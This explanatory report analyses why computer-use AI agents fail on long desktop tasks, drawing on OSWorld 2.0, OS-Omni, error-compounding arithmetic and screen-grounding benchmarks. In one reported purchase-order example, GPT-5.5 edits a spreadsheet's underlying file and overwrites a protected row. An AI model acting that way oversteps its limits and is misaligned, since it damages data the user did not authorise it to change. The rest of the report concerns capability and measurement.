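Yuan and colleagues conclude that failures cluster where agents must recover or maintain information that is not in front of them. Of the ten difficulties, they name implicit state, many items, conflicting sources and changing requirements. In their reading of the runs, agents dropped constraints from the instruction, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it.

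The best example is a purchase-order task. The user is an accountant, and the manager's rules are in a chat channel. While the agent works, new messages arrive that allow an exception for one camera, raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and change the approved supplier. An agent that read the channel only once would produce a form that followed the old rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed an approval that arrived late. Neither failure was caused by a missed click.

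The agents also did little to correct themselves. The team classed less than 7% of each model's activity as recovering from or repairing errors. Reviewers judged that 75 to 83% of runs stopped too early, with important work undone or unchecked.

Opus 4.7's failure in the purchase-order task is a clear case of bad state tracking, and the expense claim may be another. More accurate clicking would not have supplied the missing approval.

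### Signs of trouble with seeing

The scores in the table don't show that hidden information is especially difficult. Of the four difficulties that Yuan and colleagues say have the lowest scores, only changing requirements is near the bottom. On average, the five models did worse on visual precision and media editing than on hidden facts, many items or conflicting sources. Opus 4.7 scored lower on visual precision than on any of the four. The pattern is weaker for GPT-5.5, whose visual precision score is close to its average. The team fairly warns that these scores mix causes together, so its conclusion has to rest on the labels and its reading of the runs.

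Many of the tasks also require visual precision. The tag covers 45 of the 108, almost as many as any other. One of them gives the agent an engineering drawing of a support bracket and asks it to rebuild the part in FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts. The agent wrote a Python script instead of using the menus, then revised it twice, comparing the result with a reference picture each time. After 202 steps, its bracket looked plausible but scored 0.35. The holes and overall size were mostly right, but the slots and the diameter of the main cylinder were wrong.

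In another task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out of a video game recording. Opus 4.7 picked a suitable tool and kept the video's length and frame rate. About 8.5 seconds in, it put the black box on the right of the frame when the spider was on the left. Elsewhere it covered about 30% of the frame to be safe. It scored 0.69.

Both agents failed at spatial reasoning: they didn't work out exactly where things were and how they related. Neither failure was a misplaced click, because both agents worked through scripts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that basic clicking errors rarely stop these agents, but not the broader claim that vision is not a limit.

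Annotators also marked the agent as having misread the screen or missed an element in 46% of runs for Opus 4.7, 53% for Sonnet 4.6, 61% for MiniMax M3 and 20% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's figure is low partly because it worked mostly through code or direct file changes in 71% of the tasks, which gave it fewer chances to miss an element. The labels are imperfect because GPT-5.5 first assigned them from written summaries of the runs, including its own runs, and people checked them afterwards. Like the count of misclicks in the original OSWorld study, they also don't show that the error caused the agent to fail the task.

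Yuan and colleagues called a task easy for people if it takes a person less than 30 minutes, and hard for agents if the five models' average partial score was below 0.3. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 44.4% were hard for agents, and only 11.1% were easy for both. They attribute the gap to timing and visual checking, since a person closes a moving pop-up or notices a bad edit without effort, while an agent works from occasional screenshots.

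The explanation is plausible, but the 44.4% represents only four tasks, because the published percentages across 108 tasks fit only if nine were easy for people. The average also includes MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which scored about 22% overall and pull many tasks below the threshold. The four tasks show that these agents can fail at short tasks, but they are too few to establish how often vision is the reason.

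### Scores since June

Later models score much higher. Steel.dev collects results from the developers and other testers, with notes on how each party ran the test.

| System | Who ran it | Partial score | Binary score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular helped to write the benchmark |
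| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | Not listed | Offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.6% | Not listed | Average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | Not listed | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark | 68.3% | 31.4% | 500 steps |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |

The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* confirms the 72.6% figure. It describes the offline subset as the tasks that work without internet access and notes that the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading.

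The order of the rows means little because the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, and the testers used different subsets and harnesses. The set-up alone can change a model's score by two or three points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% in OpenAI's first report and 62.7% in Snorkel's run, but 65.7% on the offline subset, which may be slightly easier. Claude Opus 5 has scores of 70.6%, 70.2% and 68.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is larger, at 5.3 points, but Steel.dev lists no run of Fable 5.1 under the official settings.

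Newer results use yet another version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives partial scores on its offline set: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 83.5% for Fable 5.1, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score is seven points above its result on the older offline set, so part of the apparent progress comes from the change of version. The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and gives no binary scores.

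The missing binary scores are a problem because partial scores can be a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. Simular's Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but finished fewer tasks. Developers mostly advertise partial scores, while Epoch AI charts binary scores.

A cautious estimate of progress compares the benchmark team's June run of Opus 4.8 with Snorkel's run of Opus 5. The binary score rose from 20.6% to 31.4%, a large gain in a few months, but Opus 5 still left about two thirds of the workflows unfinished. The labels and failure counts from June describe Opus 4.7 and its contemporaries, so the mix of causes of failure may have changed since.

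### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's last two model generations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, show improvement in both clicking and long workflows. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find small targets on single, high-resolution screenshots of professional software, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. On the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that the partial score rose from 65.7% to 72.6% and the estimated time per task fell from about 75 minutes to about 40.

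The share of missed targets fell by about two thirds, while the share of lost credit fell by one fifth. If poor clicking had caused most of the lost credit, we would expect a much larger gain. These results suggest that most of the credit Sol lost on long workflows had other causes.

We can't tell how much of the 6.9-point gain came from better clicking, because OpenAI changed far more than clicking. It describes Astra as the product of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra also gained on tests that involve no screen, rising from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, where agents work through programming interfaces, and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where they type commands. Astra plans better and uses tools better, and either improvement could raise scores on long workflows without any change in clicking. OpenAI also says that Astra keeps track of earlier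 constraints when the user changes a request, an ability that Yuan and colleagues found lacking.

Claude Fable 5 offers a slightly cleaner comparison with Sol. They scored almost the same on AutomationBench, at 17.4% and 18.1% respectively, but Fable 5 scored 87.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, ten points above Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, their developers reported 66.1% for Fable 5 and 62.6% for Sol, so the ten-point advantage in clicking went with a lead of about three and a half points on the long test. However, each laboratory tested its own model, and differences in set-up can produce a gap of that size.

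Isolating the effect of clicking takes an experiment that changes only the part of the agent that finds targets.

### Length without hours: OS-Omni

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark of long tasks, appeared in November 2026. It has 300 tasks, with 48 each on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 that use a computer and an Android phone together. People needed 67.5 steps on average, compared with 15 for the original OSWorld, but only about 201 seconds. The tasks therefore test sustained operation of an interface more than hours of professional work.

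The agents see only screenshots and may act only with the mouse, keyboard or touch. The harness blocks command-line tools and scripts that change files, so agents can't use the shortcuts available on the original OSWorld. As in the original, a script checks the final state and gives no partial credit.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
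| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Computer and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

Opus 5.5 has the highest average across the rows, but that average gives the 12 combined tasks as much weight as each group of 48. In total, GPT-6 Astra solved 201 tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 200. Other models were far behind, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 30.4% and Qwen 3.8 Max at 13.1%.

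The Linux row is strong evidence that the best models can find targets and follow a plan for dozens of actions, since they beat people there without scripts. A general inability to plan or remember is therefore unlikely to explain their failures on iOS. The annotators tried to match difficulty across platforms, and people scored about the same on each. The interface differs, though, because a phone has picker wheels, on-screen keyboards and system pop-ups. The gap could also come from the harness. On Linux, agents write short mouse and keyboard code that can include several actions, while on iOS they send one structured action at a time. Apple's systems also run only on Apple hardware, which may have limited the models' practice on them.

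Shen and colleagues also read failed runs and sorted the errors into types:

| Failure type | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Choosing a neighbouring button, the wrong cell or a menu item that has gone |
| Semantic interpretation | Misreading text, labels or the state of a document |
| State tracking | Forgetting a copied value or repeating finished work |
| Persistence | Making a visible edit but never saving, sending or confirming it |
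| Timing and dialogs | Acting before a page has loaded, or typing into a pop-up |
| Input errors | Entering text in the wrong field or using another platform's shortcut |
| Transfer | Moving an incomplete or wrong file between devices |

They report that the most frequent errors involve grounding, state tracking, persistence, and platform or timing problems. They give no counts, so we can't tell from the list which stage is the bottleneck, but grounding errors are still among the most frequent even with current models.

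Some of the state-tracking errors may come from the harness. By default, agents see only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps, so they lose a value copied twenty steps earlier unless it is still on the screen. In one banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. With a longer history, it might have seen that it had already sent the money.

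## Why long action sequences fail: the arithmetic of accumulated errors

Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 fall as tasks get longer. Simple probability predicts this even for an agent that is as good at step 300 as at step 3, because each extra step is another chance to ruin the task. The same arithmetic shows that the most common kind of action isn't necessarily the bottleneck. But it assumes that steps are independent, and in real runs they affect one another.

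### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step fails the task. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success or failure on one doesn't change the odds on another. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of completing the whole task is

P(success) = p^n.

For runs as long as those on the original OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, about 30 and 318 steps, the formula gives very different results:

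| Success rate per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 4% |
| 0.995 | 86% | 20% |
| 0.998 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 73% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which success drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). With p = 0.99, success falls to 50% at 69 steps. To keep it at 50% over 318 steps, p has to be about 0.998, or one error in roughly 460 steps. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.998 would hardly show in a test of single actions, but over 318 steps it raises the success rate from about 4% to about half.

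### Adding recovery

The formula treats every error as final, but an agent that misses a button can see that nothing happened and click again. Let r be the share of errors that the agent catches and undoes. The chance of a lasting error at each step is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n.

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the lasting error rate is 0.001 per step, and success over 318 steps returns to about 73%, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and caught none. With r = 0.5, success is only 20%.

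This version assumes that the agent repairs an error at once or never. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which an error can last for several steps. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% do. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. The agent repairs an error before the run fails in 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%, of cases, and r = 0.83 with p = 0.97 gives 61% survival over 100 steps.

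No one has measured r for all the errors a computer-use agent makes. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks, identified the step that caused each failure, and restarted the agent from points up to 25 steps later to see whether it could still finish the task. GPT-5.5 recovered in 21.7% of restarts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. None of the six agents recovered when restarted 25 steps after the mistake, by which point the screenshot of it had dropped out of the agent's 20-screenshot history.

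These rates understate r, because the sample includes only errors that made a run fail and so leaves out misclicks that agents fixed immediately. The differences between kinds of error are more useful. When they restarted at the mistake itself, agents recovered from 33 of 118 execution errors, such as misclicks and typing mistakes, but from only 15 of the other 501 errors and none of the planning errors. Unlike a misclick, which usually leaves a visible trace, a bad plan produces a screen that looks normal.

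Recovery also depends on whether the agent is told to do it. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found that agents seldom restore an earlier state unprompted, but succeed more than ten times as often when given that state as an explicit goal. A harness could therefore raise r without a better model, provided something detects the error in time.

### Which kind of step is the bottleneck

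Real tasks mix easy and hard steps, and the formula handles this by multiplying the kinds together. Take a task with 30 clicks that each succeed 99% of the time and five hard decisions, such as which of two conflicting records to trust, that each succeed 70% of the time. The chance of success is

0.99^30 × 0.7^5 = 0.74 × 0.17 = 12%.

Decisions are the bottleneck, even though clicks make up 30 of the 35 steps. Perfect clicking would raise the success rate to 17%, while perfect decisions would raise it to 74%.

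If the same task needed 300 clicks, clicking would become the bottleneck without any change in the agent's abilities:

| Task | Success now | With perfect clicking | With perfect decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 clicks, 5 decisions | 12% | 17% | 74% |
| 300 clicks, 5 decisions | 0.8% | 17% | 5% |
| 300 clicks, 5 decisions, agent fixes 9 in 10 misses | 12% | 17% | 74% |

The switch comes at about 177 clicks, where 0.99^n drops below 0.7^5. In the last row, recovery reverses the switch, since 300 clicks with recovery are about as risky as 30 without. Hu and colleagues' findings suggest that this row is the most realistic of the long cases, because agents repair misclicks more easily than other errors. The row would not be realistic for software in which a wrong click sends a payment or deletes a file.

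### How well the formula fits real agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, with length defined as the time a person needs. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. If the failure rate were constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

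Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't show whether an agent's error rate changes during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent's per-step success rate p is 0.999 on half the tasks and 0.98 on the rest. It completes 76% of 30-step tasks and 36% of 318-step tasks. Someone who estimated a single p from the 30-step tasks would predict 5% for the long ones. The agent would seem to become more reliable during a task, even though its error rate within each task was constant.

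Experiments that control the number of steps are more informative, and they disagree about the direction of the formula's error. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models, mostly small or old, on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps, for 10,664 runs in all. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, p^n fitted better than a sudden threshold or a straight line, the only alternatives tested. But the formula requires constant accuracy per step, and in long runs accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On the task where the model had to choose its own tool calls, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at 4 steps, 67% of the time at 8 and 27% at 16. A constant p that gives 67% at 8 steps would give 82% at 4 and 45% at 16.

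*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on single office-style tasks done through programming interfaces, then on chains of up to 20 such tasks. Models completed 74.4% of the 20-task chains, compared with the 41.4% predicted by multiplying their single-task success rates. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last task and the earlier ones that later work depends on. The rest may be a real effect, since a model that succeeds at the start of a chain tends to succeed at the remainder.

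Zhao also tested independence directly, by giving a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, 24-step and 48-step chains of arithmetic with the same first 24 steps. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 when they were the first half of the longer one. Under independence, adding later steps should not affect the earlier ones. In a follow-up, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

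The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which fairly summarizes these results. None of the experiments used a graphical interface, so the formula is even less certain for computer-use agents.

### Where the assumptions fail

**Errors cause more errors.** Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum, supplied all the numbers and instructions, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering resisted the effect. Most current computer-use agents reason before acting, but reasoning doesn't remove a wrong figure already saved in a spreadsheet.

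**One misreading can spoil many steps.** An agent that mistakes another column for the price column will copy 40 wrong prices even if it makes every click correctly. The 40 wrong prices should count as one error in the formula. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

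**Successes and failures cluster by task.** Claude Opus 4.8 earned a 54.8% partial score on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 20.6% of tasks. If it had met each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in 11 million. Much of its credit must therefore have come from tasks where it got nearly everything right.

**Only some errors make a run fail.** In the spreadsheet task, a missed cell wasted one step, but pressing Ctrl+S would have ruined the run. The formula works only if 1 − p is the chance of an error that makes the run fail, which is smaller than the chance of a missed click and much harder to measure.

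**The number of steps varies with the agent.** The formula assumes a fixed n, but an agent can finish the same job with 200 clicks or one script, and it takes more steps when it is struggling. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the older short tasks, which implies p = 0.994 if each task takes 30 steps. On the long tasks, the formula then predicts 32% success for the 191 tool calls that Opus 4.8 made with one action per step, and 6% for the 482 it made with batching. The actual rates were 18.5% and 20.6%. The version that took two and a half times as many actions did slightly better, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how many chances there are to fail.

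### Why shares of failure need not add up to 100%

It is natural to ask what percentage of failures comes from clicking and what percentage from planning. Even in the simplest model, with independent steps, the question has more than one answer. In the task with 30 clicks and five decisions, every run falls into one of four groups:

| What went wrong | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4% |
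| Only clicks | 4.4% |
| Only decisions | 61.5% |
| Both | 21.7% |

One way to assign blame for failed runs is to ask how many would succeed if one ability were perfect. Perfect clicking would rescue 5% of them and perfect decisions 70%, while the other 25% need both. Another way is to count the failed runs that contain each kind of error. Bad clicks appear in 30% and bad decisions in 95%, with the 25% that contain both counted twice. Both calculations are correct, but only the first identifies the bottleneck. The 75% figure for misclicks in failed OSWorld runs is the second kind of count, so it doesn't show how many of those runs perfect clicking would rescue.

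The arithmetic is harder to interpret when one stage depends on another. Hu and colleagues repeated their restarts with hints for the agents. The three strongest agents together recovered in 18.0% of restarts without hints, in 24.3% when told that an earlier error existed, and in 36.8% when also told where it was and what kind. The first hint added 6.3 points and the extra detail added 12.5, but better locating alone might gain almost nothing, because an agent that never notices an error has no reason to look for it.

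## Tests of finding the right point on a single screen

Single-screen tests measure how often an agent misses its target on individual clicks, outside any larger task. This rate affects how much missed clicks hurt the agent over a long task. On the hardest of the widely used tests, the best score rose from 19% to 93% in less than two years. Weaker models still miss most small targets, partly because they receive a scaled-down screenshot. When small open models miss, they usually click another element rather than empty background.

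### One screenshot, one instruction, one point

The model receives a screenshot and a short instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and returns one point. An annotator has already drawn a rectangle around the correct button. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the rectangle, and the share of correct answers is called point-in-box accuracy. A point outside the rectangle counts as wrong, however close it is.

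*SeeClick* (2024) introduced an early test of this kind, ScreenSpot, with over 600 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites and more than 1,200 instructions. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) reported errors in about 11% of ScreenSpot's annotations and introduced a corrected version, ScreenSpot-v2, on which GPT-4o scored 20.1%. Strong open models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters now score 93 to 96%, so the test barely distinguishes between them.

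*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,581 screenshots, mostly of professional software such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. Specialists with at least five years' experience captured the screens during their normal work and marked the targets at the time. The team preferred screens larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels and turned off the operating system's enlargement of text and icons. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 4K screen (3840 by 2160 pixels), a square target of that average size would be about 76 pixels wide, and many targets are much smaller.

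| Model | Year | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B, the best model in the first test | 2025 | 18.9% |
| UI-Venus-72B with zooming | 2025 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 92.7% |

The last three figures come from OpenAI, which ran the models without tools, so they couldn't zoom in. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5 is for Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Astra missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets.

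Icons without a text label are harder to locate than labelled targets. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the labelled targets and 4.0% of the icons, while GPT-5.5 found 81.8% and 63.4%. A label gives the model a word to match, but an icon in specialist software may have a meaning that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

### What happens to a 24-pixel icon on a 4K screen

A 4K screenshot has about 8.3 million pixels, and many models accept fewer. If the limit is B pixels, the service that runs the model multiplies the width and height by

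√(B / 8,294,400).

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, measured the limits of the services they used by sending larger and larger test images. Applying the formula to a toolbar icon of 24 by 24 pixels, which has 576 pixels, gives these results:

| Model | Image limit | Icon width received | Pixels left of 576 | Width in patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.7 million pixels | 24 pixels | 576 | 0.75 |
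| GPT-5.5 | 10.2 million | 24 | 576 | 0.75 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.2 million | 20.8 | 431 | 0.74 |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.1 million | 16.8 | 282 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,000 pixels on the long side | 12.5 | 156 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 1.8 million | 11.2 | 125 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 million | 7.5 | 56 | 0.13 |

DeepSeek-V4.1 receives about a fifth of the icon's pixels, and Gemma 3 receives a tenth. DeepSeek also divides the image into patches 42 pixels wide, so an 11-pixel icon shares its patch with a much larger area of toolbar, and the model has to recover the icon's identity and position from that mixture.

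Fu and colleagues compared target size with accuracy for eight models on 100 ScreenSpot-Pro examples. The models clicked correctly on 7% of targets less than half a patch wide and on about 60% of targets at least one patch wide. Some of that gap comes from differences between the models. Gemma 3 scored lowest, at 1%, and accounts for many of the smallest targets because it has the largest patches and the smallest image limit.

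A single case gives cleaner evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol was told to click "Chip planner", an icon 23 pixels wide, and missed all three times. When the researchers enlarged the screenshot 1.5 times, making the icon slightly wider than a patch, the model hit it every time. It could identify the right icon but needed a larger image to click it accurately.

Coordinate grids are rarely too coarse for such icons, but the answer format can greatly affect a model's score. Fu and colleagues asked each model for its click in four formats: image pixels, a grid up to 1,000, fractions between 0 and 1, and a tool call. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 82% with pixels and 3% with the tool call, so testing it only with the tool call would badly understate its ability to find things on a screen.

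### How zooming helps

The usual remedy is to let the model look again at an enlarged part of the screen. In the simplest method, the model picks a point, the area around it is cropped, and the model picks again. Li and colleagues raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 18.9% to 40.2% this way. The score peaked with 1,024-pixel squares and was 25.1% with 512-pixel squares, probably because the smaller crops left out the surroundings that distinguish similar controls.

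This method fails when the first guess is far off, because the enlarged area then leaves out the target. Li and colleagues show a case in which the model first clicked a menu in a background window and then searched only there. GUI-Lens avoids this by letting the model choose a region before it commits to a point:

1. Separate software reads the text on the screen and detects buttons and icons. The model receives the screenshot, the instruction and up to 60 of these items with their positions.
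2. The model either chooses a rectangle that should contain the target or proposes a click.
3. A further call to the same model checks the choice. If it rejects the choice, the search starts again from the full screen.
4. If the model chose a rectangle, the software cuts it out with a margin of 8% on each side and enlarges it up to five times. The model then chooses again, for at most eight rounds.
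5. The software converts the final click back to screen coordinates.

Suppose DeepSeek-V4.1 is looking for the 24-pixel icon and chooses a region of 480 by 270 pixels whose top-left corner is at (3000, 100). Enlarged threefold, the region measures 1440 by 810, within the model's limit. The icon grows from 11 pixels to 72, or from a quarter of a patch to 1.7 patches. If the model clicks at (900, 450) in the enlarged picture, the software divides by three and adds the corner's coordinates, which gives (3300, 250). An error of 9 pixels in the enlarged picture is 3 pixels on the screen.

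| Model | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.5% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.6% | 72.9% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna (100 examples) | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (100 examples) | 96% | 95% |

Choosing a region to enlarge worked better than centring on the first click. The click-centred method from *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 58.6%, about 14 points below GUI-Lens. But enlarging a region does not help models that already receive the full picture and click well. With GUI-Lens, GPT-6.1 Sol hit two targets that it had missed before and missed three that it had hit. In those three cases, the final step used the enlarged region without the reasoning from earlier rounds and picked a lookalike, such as the original file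 instead of its copy.

Zooming also takes time. With GPT-5.5, a light version of GUI-Lens with at most two enlargements and no checking added about 10 points of accuracy and took 1.27 times as long as a direct click. The delay is small for one click, but it adds up over a long task because the agent zooms on every click, including the easy ones. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) describes methods that avoid this by zooming only when the model is unsure of its answer, but these methods don't zoom when the model is confident and wrong.

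### Why wrong clicks land on other buttons

*ConClick* examined where wrong clicks landed among 161,640 predictions from ten models on five datasets, using a detector to outline every button, icon and piece of text. Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, compared with about 23% to 39% expected if clicks were scattered at random. This suggests that a blurred picture and imprecise coordinates alone don't explain the misses, since they would leave many clicks in the empty space around the target.

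Different models also click on the same distractors, the wrong elements that attract clicks. Among examples that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79% had a distractor chosen by more than one model, so the errors must be partly due to the screen and the instruction. This evidence would be stronger if the ten models were independent, but several were developed from the same family of Qwen models and share some of its tendencies.

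These results suggest that many errors come from interpretation, since the model accurately clicks a real control but has matched the instruction to the wrong one. But poor perception can also cause a click on the wrong element. The model can easily mistake a blurred icon for its neighbour, and on a crowded toolbar a small error in position is enough to hit the next button. For every model and dataset, wrong clicks were at least 2.7 times as dense near the target as elsewhere, although most fell farther away.

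Fu and colleagues separated perception errors from interpretation errors more directly by asking each model to pick the target from up to eight enlarged elements, which tests recognition without requiring coordinates. GLM-5.3-Flash picked correctly 85% of the time but clicked correctly on the full screen only 19% of the time, so it mostly lacked a clear enough view. Gemma 3 picked correctly 16% of the time, barely better than guessing among eight, so a sharper picture alone would not have helped it much. The mix of the two kinds of error depends on the model. The ten models in *ConClick* all have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their pattern may not hold for GPT-6 Astra's remaining 115 errors.

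To train models to resist distractors, the *ConClick* team collected 4,292 screens on which two models had clicked the same wrong element. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked that the annotated target was right and the clicked element wrong. During training, the model being trained gives each region of the screen a score, based on how strongly it attends to that region after reading the instruction. If S⁺ is the target's score and S⁻ the distractor's, one part of the training penalty is

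log(1 + e^(0.3 + S⁻ − S⁺)).

This penalty is 0.85 when the target and distractor score the same and 0.17 when the target leads by 2, so the training rewards a clear preference for the target. Another part of the training loss ranks the target against several high-scoring regions at once, and the usual penalty for wrong coordinates still applies.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the full method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 54.7% to 66.0%. Results from versions trained without some of the method's ingredients show where the gain came from. The last column of the table covers the remaining cases, which were neither correct clicks nor clicks on wrong elements.

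| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Wrong element | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Coordinates only, random examples | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| Coordinates only, examples with distractors | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.3% |
| Full method with distractor penalties | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |

Accuracy rose by 11.3 points, but clicks on wrong elements fell by only 3.5 points. Most of the improvement came from fewer clicks on the background, and much of that reduction came from ordinary extra training. The distractor penalties themselves reduced wrong-element clicks by about two points. Choosing the right control is the harder problem, since wrong-element clicks account for almost nine in ten remaining errors.

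### Clicks that miss the box but do what was asked

Some clicks that a test marks wrong would have worked. On a website that hosts code, a change's reference number and its description often open the same page, but the test accepts only the one the annotator boxed. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often this happens by executing the clicks and comparing the results.

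The program opens a page in a browser, records its state, clicks, and records the state again. It blocks any request that would change data on the server, so every click starts from the same page. It then classifies the result as a move to another page, a new window, a submitted form, a dialog, a visible change, or no effect. A click is correct if it has the same result as a click on the annotated target.

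The team ran three strong open models on two working websites, a code-hosting site called Gitea and an online shop called Oscar. About one in five of the clicks that the box rule rejected on Gitea did what the instruction asked, as did about one in three on Oscar. Counting these clicks as correct raised every model's accuracy by about two points. The original instructions quoted the element's text, which matches every copy of a link, so the team had another model rewrite them as natural requests. With the rewritten instructions, the share of rejected clicks that did what was asked was 14% on Gitea and 35% on Oscar.

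ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still pictures, so clicks on them can't be executed. Yuan, Yao and colleagues judged 360 rejected clicks by eye, without knowing which model had made them, and two independent reviewers checked a sample. Of the 360 clicks, 6.4% would have done what was asked. The share was 14.4% on web pages but about 1% on phone and desktop screens, because ordinary apps seldom offer two controls for the same action. The overall figure fits a check by the *ConClick* team, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash judged 94% of 500 wrong-element clicks to be real errors.

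Among rejected clicks from the three strongest models, 20.6% did what was asked, compared with 2.9% for the smaller models. Crediting them would add between 0.2 and 1.8 points to a model's score. Across the 29 recent papers that the team collected, the median gap between a new model and its strongest rival of the same size was only 1.15 points. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed its score by up to 2.6 points, and none of the papers reported such variation. Small leads on ScreenSpot-v2 are therefore weak evidence that one model clicks better than another.

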